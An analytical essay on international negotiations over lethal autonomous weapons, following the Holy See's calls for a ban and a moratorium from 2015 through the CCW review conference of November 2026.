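The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and other scholars, argued in April 2018 that if lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are by definition outside meaningful human control, nobody can coherently ask for such control over them. The demand can only mean that there should be no LAWS, just as a demand that unlicensed drivers hold a licence can only mean that there should be no unlicensed drivers.

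Supporters of a ban often blurred this distinction. On 9 April, Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed the support it had heard for a pre-emptive prohibition and for "meaningful human control of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Taken literally, these demands conflict, because the first would abolish the weapons that the second would keep under supervision. Surber found that most governments in August regarded a LAWS as a weapon over which people keep some control, the opposite of ICRAC's usage. Delegations could therefore endorse "human control over LAWS" whether they wanted to abolish the weapons or buy them.

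The problem disappears if the demand for control applies to weapons in general. In a statement of 13 April published by Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked states to require control over the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, and to prohibit weapons that operate without it. ICRAC (2018) likewise spoke in August of keeping human control over "weapons systems". The requirement and the ban are then two parts of one rule. A duty of control binds the people who use a weapon, and a ban can also stop companies from developing and selling it.

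States can also define the weapons by what they do, as the Red Cross does, and leave control out of the definition. ICRAC backed the focus on what weapons do in another August statement and asked for definitions "as simple as possible but no simpler". Some weapons that select and attack targets would then pass a separate test of control, and those that failed would be illegal.

The Holy See's position is consistent on either basis, but its 2016 paper is untidy. The paper defines autonomy as the absence of supervision, then makes supervision a condition of control. It avoids a contradiction only because it allows for weapons that run unsupervised for a time while someone can still switch off the autonomous mode. It also asks the CCW to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, without exempting those that meet its own conditions. If the ban covers even these, the conditions serve no purpose. The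 2015 wording is better because it prohibits lethal weapons that can escape control, however "autonomous" is defined.

### The current negotiating text

The GGE has since drafted a characterisation in its "rolling text", which the chair revises as the talks proceed. On 26 August 2024, Balestrero thanked the chair for a draft that was "a valuable foundation upon which to build a shared understanding" (*Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024). The version of 18 December 2025 characterises the weapons by their ability to attack without an operator's intervention. It deals with human judgement and control in separate provisions, so it avoids the problem ICRAC raised.

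The GGE's wording is close to the Holy See's 2016 definition, and both begin with identifying and selecting a target. The main difference is that the Holy See wrote "without human supervision" where the GGE has "without intervention". A crew that watches its gun fire is supervising it but not intervening, so the gun fits the GGE's wording but not the plain meaning of the Holy See's. The GGE's wider wording is better for a delegation that wants strict rules, provided that the provisions on control are also strict.

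In other respects the GGE's characterisation falls short of what the Holy See asked for. It does not distinguish weapons with fixed rules from those that rewrite their own, although the mission considered predictability essential and its 2017 editorial focused on machines that learn. The mission's 2015 wording might also cover a system like Lavender, if hurried approvals amount to a loss of effective control. In August 2018 the delegation wanted states to start from the ethical implications, but the GGE's text describes only what a weapon does.

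## A preventive ban or waiting for the technology

States disagreed about how to define the weapons a rule would cover and whether to make any rule while the technology was still developing. The Holy See wanted a preventive ban, a legal prohibition adopted before a weapon is in general use. Other governments preferred a moratorium, a political declaration or existing law. The table shows who backed each option in November 2017, according to Wareham.

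| Option | Legally binding? | What would happen | Support in November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive ban | Yes | The weapons become illegal for good | 22 states, including the Holy See |
| Moratorium | It can be | Development or use stops while states negotiate | Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and the Non-Aligned Movement |
| Political declaration | No | Governments promise to follow certain principles | France and Germany, with the EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland |
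| Existing law only | Already in force | Governments apply current rules and review their own new weapons | The United States, Russia and others that opposed any new measure |

A state could support more than one of these. Backers of a moratorium wanted it to last until states agreed on a fuller ban, and the Holy See later combined the two in the same way.

### The case for acting first

On 13 November 2017, the Holy See's delegate asked for a prohibition. Jurkovič gave a reason for haste in his speech of 9 April 2018, when he warned, according to Crux, that leaving fundamental questions to autonomous systems would lead people "imperceptibly to dehumanization". If the change is imperceptible, a government that waits for a clear sign of harm may wait too long, because each new function will look like a small improvement on the last.

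He made the point more strongly on 22 November 2018, when he told the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that the weapons could end up "altering irreversibly the nature of warfare", according to Crux. He doesn't explain in the published quotations why the change would be irreversible, but the most likely reason is speed. If one army's weapons choose targets in a fraction of a second, an opponent who waits for a human decision may lose, so both sides let their weapons decide, and neither can safely stop unless the other does too.

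If that is right, banning too late is a worse mistake than banning too early. States can amend a protocol that turns out to be too strict, or leave it with a year's notice. In 2025, for example, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines. States that wait too long may be unable to undo the mistake. This is probably the best argument for a preventive ban, since it doesn't depend on predicting how well the weapons will perform. But a state that obeys a ban while its enemy cheats could lose a war, which is also hard to reverse, so the argument works only if there is some way to check compliance.

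In the same November speech, Jurkovič wanted to prevent "an arms race and the increase of inequalities and instability". Uganda and Pakistan had raised the fear of an arms race a year earlier. Each government in an arms race builds weapons because it expects its rivals to, even though all would be safer if none did. One government's restraint doesn't solve this problem, but a ban that binds everyone might. The point about inequality is less convincing now that poor states and rebel groups can buy cheap armed drones.

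Jurkovič had also argued in April that peace comes through dialogue and cooperation. This does little to support a ban in particular, because the opponents of a ban in Geneva were willing to continue the dialogue for years, provided it didn't end in a binding rule.

### The case for waiting

The United States and Britain told the November 2017 session that it was "too early" to support a prohibition. Anyone drafting an early ban has to guess which machines will turn out to be dangerous. A broad ban could outlaw a weapon that spares civilians, such as the torpedo software that delegations discussed in April 2018, while a ban that is too narrow would not cover weapons that armies build later.

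Delegates at the 1899 Hague peace conference faced the same choice over bombing from the air. They banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, after the American delegate William Crozier argued that better aircraft might one day strike accurately enough to shorten wars. Several major powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, and air forces bombed cities in both world wars. Crozier was right that bombing could become accurate, but it did so only after air raids in those wars had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The case doesn't fully support either side, since a permanent ban on bombing from balloons would probably not have stopped bombing from aeroplanes.

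Israel said that the "futuristic nature" of the weapons, and the differing opinions about them, called for careful and incremental steps. Negotiators can bargain more easily over a weapon they can examine. However, Israel's Harpy already chose its targets, so lethal autonomous weapons were futuristic only if defined narrowly. At the same session, Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to limiting the talks to future technologies.

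France and Germany proposed a middle course, with the CCW producing a political declaration and a code of conduct in 2018. Governments can agree on such texts faster than on a treaty, no parliament has to ratify them, and military powers that would refuse a ban might sign. A declaration also leaves a later treaty possible, although both governments considered a ban premature. The proposal's main weakness was that it lacked support from the military powers it was meant to include. The United States supported neither a political nor a legal agreement at that stage, and Britain, Israel and Russia also strongly opposed discussing political measures.

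Some governments feared that new rules would hold back civilian technology. In its August 2018 report, the GGE agreed that nothing done under the CCW should hold back the development of autonomous technology for peaceful purposes or limit who can obtain it. In 2017 Abi Ghanem and Saldi had suggested considering a ban on research. The concern about civilian technology is a good objection to such a ban, because a delivery robot and an armed one can share the software that finds a route and recognises people. It is a weaker objection to a ban on finished weapons. The technology panel in November 2017 generally thought that a ban would not affect other uses, and panel member Sean Legassick of Google's AI company DeepMind said that DeepMind supported a ban.

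Two of the panellists also thought that inspectors could verify a ban as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry. That seems optimistic, because inspectors can measure a stock of chemicals, whereas a software update can quickly turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

### "Technology-neutral" and "wait-and-see"

These two labels fit much of what the Holy See opposed. Jurkovič uses neither in the press quotations from his 2018 speeches, so readers have to infer his meaning from arguments the Vatican made elsewhere.

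"Technology-neutral" can mean that a technology has no moral character until somebody uses it. Pope Francis rejected that idea in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, where he wrote that science and technology "are not neutral". In its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Holy See's delegation in New York quoted the same encyclical when it asked states to regulate emerging technologies "in a preventative manner". A Vatican speaker who objected to technological neutrality would therefore most likely be using the term in this moral sense.

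The objection is convincing only for some technologies. Image-recognition code can guide an attack or a mountain rescue, so its moral character does seem to depend on its use. But the designers of a weapon that selects people and fires at them have already settled its purpose. A general could still use it well or badly, but not in a way that leaves each killing to a human decision, as the Holy See demands.

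The label can also mean that the law should treat all weapons alike, whatever their technology, as the rules on sparing civilians do. This is sensible when drafting, because rules about particular machines date quickly, and the GGE noted in 2018 that technical characteristics alone might not be enough to describe LAWS. But it is a poor reason to reject a CCW ban, since states created the CCW to make special rules for particular weapons. A ban on attacking people without a human decision would also apply equally to a neural network and a simple heat sensor, so the Holy See could accept neutrality in this second sense and still ask for its ban.

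A "wait-and-see" policy is reasonable when a government says what it is waiting for. Wareham's account of November 2017 includes no test the technology would have to pass before the United States or Britain thought the time right. Without such a test, a government can say "too early" until the weapons are in service, and then say they are too useful to give up.

Jurkovič overstated the case for prevention on 22 November 2018, when he called precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome". A ban can also work after a weapon is in use. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, and the ban greatly reduced their use and production, even though China, Russia and the United States did not join. But by then mines had been in use for decades and had killed and maimed civilians in dozens of countries.

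### The precedent of blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban cited the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as their precedent. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids states to transfer them, but it doesn't prohibit research or production. It also doesn't cover lasers that blind someone incidentally while being used for another purpose, such as measuring distance or guiding a bomb.

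Blinding laser weapons were close to use when states banned them. The US Army was developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. The Red Cross had convened doctors and military experts to establish what the weapons would do to people, and Human Rights Watch had publicised the American programmes. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and the CCW's parties adopted the protocol the following month. The American change of policy was probably decisive, because the United States could have blocked the protocol under the consensus rule.

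This history supports the Holy See's view that the CCW can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely. It also partly supports those who wanted to wait, because the negotiators of 1995 had prototypes and medical evidence and knew fairly well what they were giving up.

The analogy with blinding lasers fails in several places. Doctors can measure permanent blindness, so the protocol could define it by a level of eyesight, but no examination of a victim shows whether a human chose the target. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they kept the lasers they use for aiming. Autonomy could let weapons react faster and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and the largest military powers want both. Autonomy is also harder to decline than a blinding laser, which is a separate device, because it can be one setting on a drone that the army already owns.

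Jurkovič's precedents in November 2018 were also a poor fit for a preventive ban. He asked states to make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS" (Catholic News Agency, 2018), as the CCW had done with other weapons. Crux's report gives the ban on land mines and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, though perhaps the reporter supplied them. Neither treaty was preventive or came from the CCW. States negotiated the mine ban outside it, and the non-proliferation treaty allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons for the time being.

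### From ten principles to a moratorium

The GGE finished its work for 2018 without recommending a ban, and the Holy See did not block its August report. Most of the report's ten guiding principles restate duties that governments already had. One is that the law of armed conflict continues to apply fully to all weapons, and another is that machines should not be treated as if they were human. The report records both a proposal to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control over the critical functions and the view that "no further legal measures were needed".

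Three months later, in March 2019, Jurkovič told the GGE that the growing use of autonomous weapons endangered global peace and stability, as CatholicPhilly reported. His appeal did not change the group's direction. Later that year the CCW's parties endorsed the principles, which by then numbered eleven, but still did not open negotiations on a treaty.

By 2021 the Holy See was suggesting institutions as well as a prohibition. It submitted a working paper on turning ethical concerns into a framework of rules, and Vatican diplomats proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence to oversee the development of such systems, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). At the CCW's review conference that December, the mission's chargé d'affaires, Monsignor John Putzer, expressed disappointment at the lack of results, which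 Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) attributed to resistance from countries including the United States, Britain and Russia.

On 26 August 2024 Balestrero asked the GGE for a "solid legally binding instrument" and, until states had one, "an immediate moratorium" on developing and using the weapons. The Vatican had made the request before, as the headline of Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) shows. That autumn the Holy See Mission in New York supported the UN Secretary-General's target of a treaty by 2026.

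A moratorium makes sense for a delegation that has waited ten years for a ban. Governments can agree to a pause more easily than to a permanent renunciation, and a pause addresses the objection that nobody yet knows enough to write a good treaty. But it still depends on the consent of the governments building the weapons, and the balloon prohibition of 1899 shows what can happen when a temporary rule expires.

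Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, kept this policy. In February 2026 the Vatican diplomat Daniel Pacho repeated the request for a moratorium and warned that autonomous weapons were "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). On 30 October the pope encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as quoted in Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026).

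The Holy See's paper for that meeting, dated 19 November 2026, is more specific than anything known from 2018. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026) reports that the Holy See asks for a binding agreement, with a moratorium in the meantime, and appeals for political will before it is too late. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its request for a "clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that target people or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana reports that other autonomous weapons would be regulated.

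This is narrower than the ban on all LAWS that Jurkovič wanted, and easier to defend. It could let a navy keep its missile-defence gun. The second category may still be very wide, because a Harpy that attacks a radar can be expected to kill the radar's crew. Governments would have to decide whether those deaths count as "accidental".

### The weapons in use by 2026

By 2026 a ban could no longer be wholly preventive, and under the Red Cross's broad definition it never could have been. It is harder to tell whether machines are already selecting people to kill. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not establish that any of them had selected and killed a person by itself. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can complete an attack on their own after jamming cuts the signal, but an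 operator has usually picked the target first.

Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not spread widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners have good reason to stress how common the weapons are, so their admission that use is still limited deserves some weight. Limited use also means that a ban on weapons that target people could still come before most armies have them. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

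### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states favoured a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Israel, Russia and the United States were among those opposed.

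*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wire reports agree with him about the result. States began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main terms in brackets and offered "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". The "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday would mostly have specified and codified existing law. Overnight, the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument that might be only partly binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both, and by half past three both were gone from the text.

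The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. The agreement gives the talks a text to produce and a deadline, which the 2018 mandate did not. But because the parties must agree by consensus, any of them can block the text or insist that it stay voluntary.

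In 2017 the United States said it was too early for a ban. Nine years later, with weapons of this kind appearing in wars, it still opposed binding rules, so lack of knowledge about the technology cannot have been the only obstacle. Even so, the Holy See may not have been able to get its ban in 2018, because the same governments already had a veto. Support for new law did grow during the wait, from 22 states that wanted a ban in 2017 to around 100 that wanted binding rules in 2026, although some of the 100 would allow weapons that the 22 wanted to prohibit.

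Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, and The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former officers want governments to be ready for that. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined. The Holy See has experience of this route from the negotiations on cluster munitions, which produced a strong ban in 2008 without China, Russia or the United States.
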